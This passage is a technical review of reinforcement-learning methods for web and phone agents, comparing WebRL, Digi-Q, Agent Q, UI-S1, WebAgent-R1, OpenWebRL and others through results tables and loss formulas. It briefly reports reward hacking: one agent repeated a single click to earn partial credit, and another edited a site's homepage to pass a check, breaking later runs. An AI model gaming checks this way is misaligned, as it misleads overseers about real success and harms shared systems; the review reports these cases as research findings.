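For Llama-3.1-8B, the warm start added 15.8 points and the eight phases added another 21.8. WebRL beats DigiRL by about 12 points with both smaller models (20 tasks with one and 19 with the other). The sampling error of each difference is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain a lead this large with both models. However, filtered behaviour cloning and AWR trained only on the attempts from WebRL's first phase, while DigiRL trained on that phase's tasks for eight rounds.

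Qi and colleagues also repeated the WebRL training with four random seeds. The success rate varied, partly because GPT-4o wrote different tasks each time, but it ended above all the baselines.

The larger Llama model led the smaller one by 2.4 points after the warm start and by 6.7 points after WebRL. In the conference proceedings abstract, Qi and colleagues report 47.3% for the larger model instead of 49.1%, a difference of three tasks.

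When WebRL appeared in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo with a simple prompt completed 17.6% of the same tasks. WebPilot, a more elaborate system built on GPT-4o, had reached 37.2% on the full WebArena.

The improvement was uneven across the websites:

| Llama-3.1-8B, success rate (%) | After the warm start | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| Shop admin panel | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Discussion forum | 36.8 | 63.2 |
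| Shop | 17.8 | 31.1 |
| Map | 33.3 | 36.7 |

On map tasks, the agent improved at first and then got worse. Qi and colleagues suspect that getting better at the shop and admin panel tasks made it worse at the map tasks. If so, the replay buffer and the KL constraint reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

WebRL agents also got stuck midway less often than agents trained by imitation, which often kept scrolling down without making progress when they had to analyse a table in the admin panel. A critic can discourage such loops by giving the tenth scroll a lower value than the first.

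### Removing one part at a time

Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with different WebRL components removed. Without the replay buffer, the agent got worse over time and finished at 24.8%, only about four points above the warm start. Without both the buffer and the KL-constrained update, it finished at 20.0%, slightly below the warm start. Removing only the KL-constrained update gave 32.7%, and removing only the curriculum gave 34.5%. These two scores differ by three tasks, too few to show which component matters more.

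The replay buffer therefore made the largest difference, but part of its effect may come from the original demonstrations. In the pseudocode, the buffer initially contains these demonstrations, while in the written description it contains the agent's own attempts at the same tasks. If the pseudocode is right, the agent without replay stopped training on the demonstrations after the warm start. A run that replayed only the demonstrations would show how much the agent's later successes add.

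The run without the KL-constrained update doesn't isolate the effect of the KL constraint either, because Qi and colleagues replaced the entire loss with imitation of successes, so the agent also stopped learning from failures. Their experiment with different values of $\beta$ over a single phase tests the constraint better. With $\beta = 0.01$, which lets the policy move almost freely, the agent did badly with or without replay. Without replay, it also did worse when $\beta$ was 1 or more, because the policy could hardly change, but with replay it still did well at large values.

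To test the curriculum separately from the algorithm, Qi and colleagues also trained DigiRL on tasks generated in WebRL's way. DigiRL improved considerably but remained behind WebRL. Without the curriculum, WebRL scored 32.7% or 34.5% against ordinary DigiRL's 30.3%, a lead of only four to seven tasks. Most of WebRL's 12-point lead therefore depends on having new tasks to practise, and the experiments don't clearly show that its loss and replay buffer are better than DigiRL's filters on a fixed set of tasks.

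### What AutoGLM and MobileRL kept

Some of the same researchers soon used WebRL in a larger system, AutoGLM (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024). It kept the curriculum, the KL-constrained update and the filtered replay, but divided the agent in two. A planner describes in words what to click, such as the "Submit" button at the bottom right, and a separate model, the grounder, finds its coordinates. AutoGLM completed 55.2% of WebArena-Lite, 12 points more than GLM-4-9B had with WebRL. The grounder may account for much of this gain, since it raised an untrained, screenshot-based GPT-4o agent's score from 18.2% to 27.3%. On AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, AutoGLM completed 36.2% of the tasks.

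A year later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, replaced more of the method. They dropped the critic and the squared loss in favour of a variant of GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Instead of generating tasks, they used fixed sets of about 2,000 for AndroidWorld and 1,100 for AndroidLab. (Members of the group also built ComputerRL, for desktop agents.) They kept three ideas from WebRL in altered form:

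| | WebRL | MobileRL |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Demonstrations | Demonstrations without reasoning, then with reasoning added |
| Replay | Successful actions of medium perplexity | The attempts with the highest advantage, mostly rare successes on hard tasks |
| Task difficulty | The critic removes tasks that look too easy or too hard | A task that fails every time for two epochs becomes less frequent, and is eventually removed |

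MobileRL also gives slower successes a smaller reward. If the shortest successful attempt at a task took $T_{\min}$ steps, a success that took $T$ steps gets a reward of $1 - \alpha(T - T_{\min})/T$. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that takes 20 steps gets half the full reward if the shortest success took 10. Without this correction, long successes would have more influence on training because they contain more steps.

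The best MobileRL agent completed 80.2% of AndroidWorld tasks and 53.6% of AndroidLab tasks. On AndroidWorld, its base model scored 7.7%. The two supervised stages raised that to 66.2%, and reinforcement learning added the last 14 points. The supervised warm start therefore accounted for a much larger share of the improvement than in WebRL.

Xu and colleagues tested the components on AndroidWorld with a smaller model, and averaged each result over three runs:

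| Version | AndroidWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.1 |
| Without the reward for shorter attempts | 69.1 |
| Without the removal of hopeless tasks | 64.8 |
| Without replay | 63.6 |
| Without replay or the reward for shorter attempts | 58.5 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.8 |

Replay again contributed more than any other single component, but its 7.5 points were less than half of what it contributed in WebRL. The agent that kept practising hopeless tasks was still improving when training ended, so removing them may mainly save time.

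The better agent also lost a little of its earlier skill during reinforcement learning. Its score fell from 77.5% to 73.9% on the harder instructions in AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone actions that was used only in the warm start. Part of this drop may not be forgetting, because a test against recorded actions can mark a different but equally good action as wrong.

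## Can single actions be credited without much new interaction?

When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, the data doesn't show which of ten clicks decided the outcome. DigiRL and WebRL estimate each click's contribution by comparing the value of the page before the click with the value after it. They can do this only for clicks the agent made. If the agent clicked "Clear all" on the orders page, its attempt doesn't show whether removing the old filters one by one would have worked as well.

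The direct way to judge an action is to return to the page and try the alternatives several times each, because any one attempt can fail for unrelated reasons. But the back button doesn't undo a submitted form. Hu and colleagues add that the same action can have different results because of network delays and pages that update while the agent is working. Restarting the task for each attempt is slow. Trying four alternatives ten times each, at every step of a ten-step task, takes 400 attempts, or nearly two hours at the speed of DigiRL's 64 emulators. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as a model that predicts the outcome of an untried action.

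### ArCHer's two levels

For a language model, an "action" can mean one token or a whole command. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses both meanings. At the upper level, a whole command, such as a search for a black queen-sized bed, is one action, and a critic learns to estimate its value from all past attempts. At the lower level, each token is an action, and a policy gradient trains the model to write commands with high estimated values. Only the upper level needs data from the environment.

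With this division, the critic does not have to pass the reward back through every token. On one ArCHer task, a purely token-level method took more than ten days to converge, while filtered behaviour cloning took less than a day. ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much data as on-policy methods such as PPO, although it still collected new attempts during training. Its tests used simplified environments such as WebShop, a simulated shop.

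### Digi-Q

*Digi-Q* applies the upper-level critic to real phone screens and trains it entirely on stored attempts. AutoUI, the model DigiRL started from, collected 1,008 attempts at General tasks and 1,296 at Web Shopping tasks. Training has three stages.

The first stage trains a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, to take actions into account. Without this training, the model often failed to predict whether a click would open a new page. A program compares the pixels of the screens before and after each recorded action, and labels the action "yes" if they differ by more than a threshold. LLaVA learns to predict the label from the earlier screen and the action. The label is crude, since a reloading advert changes many pixels and a ticked box changes few, but it requires no human effort.

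The second stage freezes LLaVA and trains small networks on its internal features, which leaves only about 1% of the parameters to adjust. One network estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, and another estimates the state value $V(s)$:

$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2\big], \qquad L(V) = \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a')\big)^2\big]$$

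Here $s'$ is the next screen, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which make training more stable. This method, *temporal-difference learning*, uses the value of the screen an action led to as the action's target, whereas DigiRL's value functions use the final outcome. If two attempts both click "Clear all" and reach the same page, but only one then sorts the orders correctly and succeeds, training on outcomes gives the click a target of 1 in the successful attempt and 0 in the other. Temporal-difference learning gives the click the same target in both, based on every attempt that passed through a similar page.

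In the third stage, a behaviour-cloned copy of the agent proposes $N = 16$ actions for each recorded screen. The critic ranks them, and the agent imitates the best one, $a^*$, if its advantage is large enough:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a^*) - V(s) > 1/H\}\,\log\pi(a^*\mid s)\Big]$$

The threshold is the same as in DigiRL, and $H$ is again the step limit. The 16 proposed actions don't have to be executed, and imitation avoids the instability of negative weights. If the agent would choose a good action 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that 16 proposals include it. If it would choose the action 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%, so the agent is still unlikely to learn actions that it hardly ever proposes at the start.

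| Test success (%) | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, the starting point | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning, offline | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 43.8 ± 1.7 |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 ± 4.7 | 47.6 ± 4.2 |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.1 |
| DigiRL, offline-to-online | 74.5 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Digi-Q beats offline DigiRL by 12.2 and 10.4 points and roughly matches the version of DigiRL that collects new attempts. It also beat offline DigiRL when both learned from only 256 attempts. The main results still required more than a thousand attempts per task group, so the main practical gain is that developers can collect them all in advance. These results call for some caution because Gemini scored the tests, and it had overrated offline DigiRL in the original experiment.

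Changing one part at a time on Web Shopping had large effects:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Digi-Q | 58.0 |
| Critic uses DigiRL's image and text features | 47.6 |
| Critic learns from final outcomes | 37.5 |
| Policy gradient replaces best-of-16 imitation | 37.5 |
| LLaVA without the first stage | 31.9 |
| AWR replaces best-of-16 imitation | 19.4 |

Digi-Q gets exactly the same score as offline DigiRL when it uses DigiRL's features, so its lead depends on the features from its fine-tuned vision-language model. No run tested DigiRL with those features, which might have improved its score too.

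The AWR result is a useful comparison because AWR used the same critic as Digi-Q. AWR moved the policy about as far from the data as Digi-Q did, with a KL divergence of 2.84 against 3.28, but apparently in a worse direction. On each screen, AWR could imitate only the recorded action, while Digi-Q could choose from 16 candidates. Success also rose steadily as the number of candidates, $N$, increased from 1 to 16.

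The critic's estimates become less reliable as the agent moves away from the behaviour in the stored data. *Digi-Q* identifies this as an obstacle to using the method in a continuing online loop.

### Preferences from a tree of attempts

*Agent Q* does go back and try alternatives. On each page, the model proposes several actions. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a branch, favouring branches that have done well or that it has seldom tried, and records how each one turned out. Because successes are rare, a language model also rates the proposals. A weighted mix of the two scores identifies a better action $a_w$ and a worse action $a_l$ on the same page, and the agent learns from such pairs with DPO:

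$$L = -\,w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(a_w) - \log\rho(a_l)]\big)$$

Here $\rho(a)$ is the model's probability of choosing action $a$ on this page, divided by the reference policy's probability of choosing it. Ordinary DPO sets the weight $w$ to 1. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse action to the better one.

On a real restaurant-booking site, this raised Llama-3 70B's success rate from 18.6% to 81.7% after one day of autonomous data collection. Adding tree search at test time raised it to 95.4%. These gains are very large, but they come from a single site and one kind of task.

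The method needs a lot of interaction and a way to undo actions, and *Agent Q* acknowledges that undoing them is not always possible on real sites. To collect preference data on WebShop, *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) allows up to 30 search iterations with five sampled actions, in a tree at most ten steps deep. If every iteration tries five new actions, that makes 150 actions for a task that needs ten or fewer. The extra actions do no harm in a simulated shop, but wrong bookings on a live site inconvenience restaurants.

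In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) build the tree without rewinding. The agent attempts each task $K$ times from the start (they don't report $K$), and a program merges the attempts wherever they reach the same state. Two states count as the same if their web addresses match and either the screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the address last changed. This rule could merge pages that differ in some hidden way, such as in the contents of a shopping basket.

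Merging also showed that 38.7% of the outcome labels in the paper's Online-Mind2Web data conflicted, because the same action in the same state appeared in both a successful attempt and a failed one.

TGPO instead scores each action. It gives points for a valid format and for having the expected effect on the page, subtracts a point for returning to an earlier state, and adds a progress term:

$$R_{\text{subgoal}} = \frac{L_{\min}}{d(s_0\to s_t) + \min d(s_t\to s_{\text{goal}})}$$

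The numerator is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and the denominator is the steps taken so far plus the fewest still needed. If the shortest route has six steps, an agent that has taken three and needs three more scores 1. An agent that has taken five and needs three more scores 0.75.

Pairs of actions from the same state then go into the DPO loss, with a weight $w$ equal to the difference between their rewards divided by the standard deviation of the rewards at that state. Chen and colleagues intend this weight to emphasise the most important decisions. But at a state with only two actions, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the difference, so $w$ is the same however large the difference is.

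TGPO raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 26.8% to 38.4%. KTO, which learns from actions labelled good or bad rather than from pairs, scored 27.1% with outcome labels and 34.4% with labels from the tree, which is good evidence for merging. DPO on pairs from the tree scored 34.0%. TGPO beat it by about 13 tasks out of 300, a difference small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test tasks, so the agents may have trained on the tasks they were tested on.

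### Rewarding a match with a recording

Single-step reinforcement learning needs no browser during training because it uses recorded demonstrations, split into separate steps. At each step, the model receives the recorded page and the actions that led to it, generates several possible next actions, and gets a reward for each one that matches the recorded action $\tilde a$.

The expected reward is simply $\pi(\tilde a\mid s)$, the probability of a match, and its gradient is

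$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s) = \pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)$$

That is the behaviour-cloning gradient, scaled by how likely the model already is to choose the action. The method treats every recorded step as right, so it provides no new information about which steps matter. Its advantage over behaviour cloning is that nobody has to supply the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because training reinforces whatever reasoning led to the recorded action.

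In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to WorkArena, a benchmark of 33 kinds of office task on the ServiceNow platform. Scripts supplied the correct actions for 330 training configurations. An exact match earned 1 point, and a match of the action type alone earned 0.1. A valid format added 0.1, and any text after the action subtracted 0.9.

| WorkArena success (%) | 3B | 7B | 14B |
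|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.6 | 9.4 | 23.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.6 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 39.6 | 46.8 |

The test used new configurations of the same 33 kinds of task, so it doesn't measure how well the agents handle unfamiliar kinds. When Zhuang and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the correct action, the agent began to hack the reward by repeating one common click regardless of the page.

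Exact matching has its own problem, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call *partial verifiability* in *GUI-Libra*: an action that doesn't match the recording may still be valid. Suppose the recording clicks "Clear all" to remove some filters. Of eight proposed actions, two match, three start removing the filters one by one, and three are wrong. GRPO, which compares each proposal with the group average, gives the two matches an advantage of 1.73 and the other six −0.58, so training discourages the three valid alternatives as much as the three mistakes. Recordings also contain errors. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the samples in AndroidControl have a wrong action type or position.

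They derive a lower bound on the success rate $J$ over $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi) \ge 1 - H\,C(\pi)\,\big(1 - M_{\text{off}}(\pi) - \bar\eta_\pi\big)$$

$M_{\text{off}}$ is the average probability of the recorded action, and $\bar\eta_\pi$ is the average probability of other valid actions, so the bracket is the chance of an invalid action on the recorded pages. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all pages, of how often the agent visits a page to how often that page appears in the recordings. For a ten-step task with a 2% error rate, the bound guarantees at least 80% success if $C = 1$, but 0% if $C = 5$. The bound also assumes that the agent visits only pages that appear in the recordings.

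Yang and colleagues keep a KL constraint during training, which other single-step methods often drop, so that the agent stays near the recorded pages. They also shrink negative advantages, and shrink them most when few proposals match the recording, because a mismatch is then more likely to be a valid alternative. This shrinking can help, but it is sensitive to its settings.

The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 81,000 recorded steps, first by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning on 40,000 of them. It improved from 30.4% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, from 15.3% to 26.6% on WebArena-Lite-v2, and from 19.3% to 28.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Recordings alone can therefore improve an agent on live tasks, but these gains combine both stages and don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

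### Imitating a rollout on recorded screens

In single-step training, the history in the model's input comes from the demonstrator. In use, the history contains the model's own earlier reasoning and actions, which may be worse. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, reduce this mismatch with what they call semi-online training:

1. The model sees the first recorded screen, writes its reasoning and chooses an action.
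2. If the action matches the recording, the model gets the next recorded screen, and its own output goes into the history.
3. If the action doesn't match, a *patch* puts the recorded action into the history instead, and the attempt continues. After a set number of patches, the next mismatch ends it.
4. Each step earns up to 1 point for format, action type and exact match. It also earns a discounted share of the points for later steps, up to the first mismatch.
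5. The update compares several such attempts at the same recording, both step by step and as a whole.

With the discount factor of 0.5, a fully correct last step earns 1 point, while a correct step followed by two more earns $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$. An action therefore gets more credit if the model can continue well from it.

Lu and colleagues compared training methods on the same data, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

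| Success (%) | AndroidWorld | General phone tasks | Web phone tasks | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 21.7 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 46.7 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 53.3 |
| Semi-online only | 30.4 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 57.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, then semi-online | 34.0 | 74.3 | 40.2 | 60.9 |

The semi-online method scores highest on all four tests. On AndroidWorld, it beats single-step training by about 17 tasks out of 116, which is too many to put down to chance. Its total gain over the untrained model is less certain, because the untrained model scores 22.0% on AndroidWorld with a different prompt. The gain is either 19.1 or 12.0 points, depending on which prompt the untrained model is given.

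*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds attempts from recordings, but ends each one at the first invalid action. It samples eight actions at every recorded step, then joins the first sample from each step into one attempt, the second samples into another, and so on. Each action is scored by its closeness to the recorded one. An attempt's total reward is its average score, plus the fraction of the recording it covered, plus 1 if it finished the task. For example, an attempt that averages 0.9 and covers six of ten steps before going wrong has a total of 1.5. The invalid action gets about −1, so the six valid ones share 2.5, or roughly 0.42 each.

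SOLAR-RL started from the same model as UI-S1, trained on about 15,000 recordings, and reached 33.7% on AndroidWorld, averaged over four runs. On recordings of 14 or more steps, its step accuracy peaked at about 66%, while plain GRPO levelled off at 58% to 60%.

The AndroidWorld scores don't show which way of using recordings is best, because even the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores differently from paper to paper:

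| Method | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra | 7.8 | 29.6 |
| UI-S1 | 14.9 or 22.0 | 34.0 |
| SOLAR-RL | not given | 33.7 |

GUI-Libra uses single-step reinforcement learning and has the lowest final score, but its gain may be the largest. The poor result for single-step training in the UI-S1 comparison may therefore be partly due to how that comparison was set up.

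### When the policy leaves the recorded path

A recording doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. UI-S1 uses patches to work around this, and Lu and colleagues varied how many they allowed. With 1,000 training samples, AndroidWorld success was 30.0% with no patches, 34.0% with one and 34.5% with no limit. Patches help because the model seldom reaches the later steps of a recording without them. They work best when they contain only the action. When a single patch also included reasoning written by another model, success fell to 24.6%, perhaps because the reasoning didn't resemble the agent's own.

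A patch lets training continue, but it returns the agent to the recorded path as if it had never left. Training therefore doesn't show whether the agent's own action would have worked, and the agent gets no practice recovering from failed actions. SOLAR-RL has the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues note that their agent can't encounter pop-ups, delays or rare app behaviour that the recordings lack, and don't consider the method a replacement for live interaction.

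## How does end-to-end on-policy training work?

In end-to-end on-policy training, the agent attempts whole tasks in a working browser and learns only from the attempts it has just made, not from recordings. WebAgent-R1 trains agents on self-hosted copies of websites, and OpenWebRL trains them on live ones. Both use a multi-turn version of GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems.

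### Comparing attempts at the same task

GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The current policy tries the task $G$ times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. If attempt $i$ gets the outcome reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the agent tries to list Jennifer White's cancelled orders eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failure has one of $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. Other results give different weights:

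| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, as DigiRL's task-level filter does. Unlike DigiRL, it also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely.

Every token the agent wrote during an attempt, from the first click to the final answer, gets that attempt's advantage. Training therefore discourages a useful click in a failed attempt, but these errors average out over many attempts. Suppose the task starts on the orders page, where the agent succeeds 40% of the time overall and 60% of the time after clicking "Clear all". Without the division by the standard deviation, a success has an advantage of 0.6 and a failure has an advantage of −0.4. Attempts that include the click then average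 $0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which is the click's true advantage. The method needs many attempts to approximate this average because each one gives either 0.6 or −0.4.

The group's mean reward replaces the critic. The agent trains on each batch of attempts and then discards it, so there is no replay buffer either. Developers don't need an ORM on sites where a program can check the result. However, the agent has to attempt each task several times, whereas a critic can estimate the advantage from a single attempt.

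Agents can still hack the reward when a program checks their work. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to order hardware through a catalogue. It edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form, which satisfied the check. The link remained after the attempt ended, and such changes caused other agents to fail later.

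### The clipped update

Developers usually make several updates on each batch, so the model soon differs a little from the one that made the attempts. For each token, the ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the model now, divided by its probability when the agent wrote it. Wei and colleagues give each token in attempt $i$ the value

$$g = \min\big(\rho A_i,\; \bar\rho A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

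Here $\bar\rho$ is the same ratio, clipped to stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The last term is a KL constraint, which Wei and colleagues keep very weak ($\beta = 0.001$). The loss is minus the average of $g$, taken first over the tokens of each step, then over the steps of each attempt, and finally over the $G$ attempts. In an attempt with $T_i$ steps, each step therefore counts with a factor of $1/T_i$.

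At the first update every ratio is 1, and the loss has the same gradient as an ordinary policy-gradient method. After that, clipping limits how much the agent can learn from one batch. For example, if a token had a probability of 50% when the agent wrote it and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 60% in a successful attempt or falls below 40% in a failed one. This prevents a stored failure from pushing a probability down indefinitely, which can happen when old data has negative weights. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so an action that keeps failing can still become very rare.

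*OpenWebRL* drops the KL constraint and raises the upper limit to 1.28, which lets the probability of successful actions increase a little more. It also removes the factor $1/T_i$. With that factor, each step of a 20-step success counts a quarter as much as each step of a 5-step success, and the hardest tasks tend to need the most steps. The average attempt on Online-Mind2Web shrank from 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 rounds of training, even though giving long successes more influence could have taught the agent to take unnecessary steps. This may be because long failures now count for more too.

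The team also varied how many times the agent trained on each batch. Training was slow with one pass and worked best with two. With three, the training reward stayed high, but success on the test tasks peaked early and then declined. Apparently, reusing data too many times can hurt performance even when the data is only a few updates old.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all of them succeed. With a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group contains no success is $(1-p)^G$:

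| Success rate on every task | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 8 with only successes |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 61% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0% | 43% |

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard, which is the best case for a given average. If an agent always completed 6% of the tasks and never completed the others, it would learn nothing from any group. Besides saving time, a warm start that lifts the success rate from 6% to 20% can more than double the share of groups that the agent learns from.

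In work on phone agents, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. For these groups, only the KL constraint affects the update, and it pulls the agent back towards its starting policy.

A common remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups with identical rewards and collects more until the batch is full. This keeps the batch size steady, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it discards a group only after the agent has finished every attempt in it. At a success rate of 6%, filling a batch with 48 useful groups of eight attempts would take about 980 attempts, compared with about 460 at a success rate of 20%.

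Another option is to give the agent a correct action to imitate when a group fails. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in single-step training on recorded pages. It uses GRPO on a group only if the group's rewards differ and at least one proposed action is good enough. For many of the other groups, the agent imitates the recorded action instead. Because the rewards have four levels, the best of several wrong actions would get a positive advantage without the quality condition. The fallback works because every recorded page comes with a correct action, which an agent on a live website usually doesn't have.

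### WebAgent-R1

Wei and colleagues trained their agents on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the WebArena-Lite test set and used WebArena's own checks as the reward. The agents read pages as HTML. They learned first by behaviour cloning from the scripted demonstrations in WebArena-Lite, then through multi-turn GRPO. The attempts in a group ran in parallel, each in its own browser with its own cookies.

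The agent's input is limited to 16,384 tokens, so a short placeholder replaces each earlier page while all the actions stay, as in WebRL. Wei and colleagues call this dynamic context compression. The agent can still see that it clicked "Orders", but it can't reread the dashboard. To use a number from an earlier page, it must have written that number in its output.

| Success on WebArena-Lite (%) | Before training | After behaviour cloning | After on-policy training |
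|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

The Llama row covers more than one training run. According to the paper's appendix, on-policy training of this model started from the checkpoint that the WebRL team released, which was apparently the finished WebRL agent. If so, most of the rise from 8.5% to 44.8% came from WebRL's training.

Qwen2.5-3B gives a cleaner measure of what multi-turn GRPO adds. It completed 33 of the 165 test tasks after behaviour cloning and 56 after on-policy training, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Success rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on GitLab tasks but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on discussion forum tasks. The forum has few test tasks, so the fall could be due to chance, but WebRL's agent also seemed to get worse at one site while improving on others.

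Wei and colleagues then varied the training Qwen2.5-3B received before reinforcement learning. One version skipped behaviour cloning, began reinforcement learning at 6.1%, and got slightly worse. It often left out required parts of an action, such as which element to click, so it rarely earned a reward.

The other version learned to reason at length from demonstrations in which a larger model, QwQ-32B, had written a detailed explanation for each action. This raised its success rate after behaviour cloning to 24.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it only to 30.3%, below the ordinary version's 33.9%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the fixed reasoning patterns limited the agent's exploration. The final scores differ by only six tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.

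The way QwQ-32B produced the explanations may also have mattered, because its prompt included the correct next action and asked for the thinking behind it. The agent learned to imitate justifications for known answers, which may be poor practice for finding an answer. Long reasoning is probably not the problem, because OpenWebRL's model also reasons before each action and improved a great deal.

### OpenWebRL

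The main model in *OpenWebRL* is Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. For the warm start, a related model with 235 billion parameters attempted about 15,600 tasks, four times each, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. *OpenWebRL* kept the shortest success for each task and limited the tasks per website, which left 412 trajectories from 70 websites. It then trained the small model to imitate these trajectories for three epochs.

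For reinforcement learning, the team took about 2,200 tasks from WebGym's collection after removing near-duplicates and tasks that overlapped with the tests. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each sampled task five times in separate browsers.
2. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it follows the required format and the judge approves it. It gets −1 if it ends because of repeated format errors, and 0 otherwise.
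3. Dynamic sampling discards groups with identical rewards, and the agent keeps attempting tasks until there are 48 useful groups.
4. The agent makes two passes over these 240 attempts with the clipped update.

The agent could take up to 15 steps per attempt in the first 90 rounds and up to 30 in the next 50. It made about 54,000 attempts in all. Updates over the 140 rounds used 33,600 attempts, so if the total covers both stages, almost 40% of the attempts never contributed to an update.

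| Success on Online-Mind2Web (%) | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0 | 38.7 |
| After the warm start | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| After on-policy training | 67.0 | 67.0 |

The 4B agent also did slightly better than its 235-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 63.7%. That difference is ten tasks out of 300 and could be chance, but an agent that only imitated the teacher would be unlikely to match the teacher's score.

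These scores depend on access to the websites. The official evaluation used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and reduces blocking. *WebHarbor* (2026), which builds offline copies of popular websites, found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in its own tests. Blocking can also add noise to training. Dynamic sampling discards a group if the website blocks every attempt in it, but if the website blocks only some attempts, the update may penalise actions that did not cause the failure.

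When the team turned dynamic sampling off, the training reward and test results became less stable. The number of useful groups then varied from round to round, so some updates used very little data.

The team also compared multi-turn GRPO with filtered behaviour cloning from the same warm start. Filtered behaviour cloning did well on the training reward at first, but its test success fell steadily to below 30%, while GRPO's rose above 50%. These tests used a different protocol from the official one and excluded attempts that broke off for technical reasons. The comparison is somewhat biased towards GRPO, because the behaviour cloning agent trained without dynamic sampling. *WebGym* gained 16.7 points with filtered behaviour cloning on live websites, so the decline may be due to this particular set-up.

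### Short attempts first

Early in training, an agent often gets lost and uses up its remaining steps without finishing the task. A lower step limit shortens these failed attempts but rules out tasks that need more steps. OpenWebRL therefore starts with a limit of 15 steps and raises it later. AgentGym-RL, an earlier framework for training language-model agents, also varied the length of interaction during training, according to *GROW* (2026).

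| Step limit during training | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) | DeepShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, then 30 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| 30 throughout | 66.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| 15 throughout | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| 10 throughout | 70.6 | 60.7 | 57.3 |

All these agents could take up to 30 steps in the test. The clearest results are the 10-step agent's low scores on the two benchmarks with longer tasks and the 7.4-point gap on WebVoyager between the first two rows. The other advantages of the two-stage schedule are small, and may come partly from extra training if the agents with a fixed limit stopped after the first 90 rounds.

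A step in OpenWebRL is a single output that can include several actions, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. Its 15 steps can therefore include more actions than 15 steps in WebAgent-R1, where each output contains one action.

### What the agent remembers

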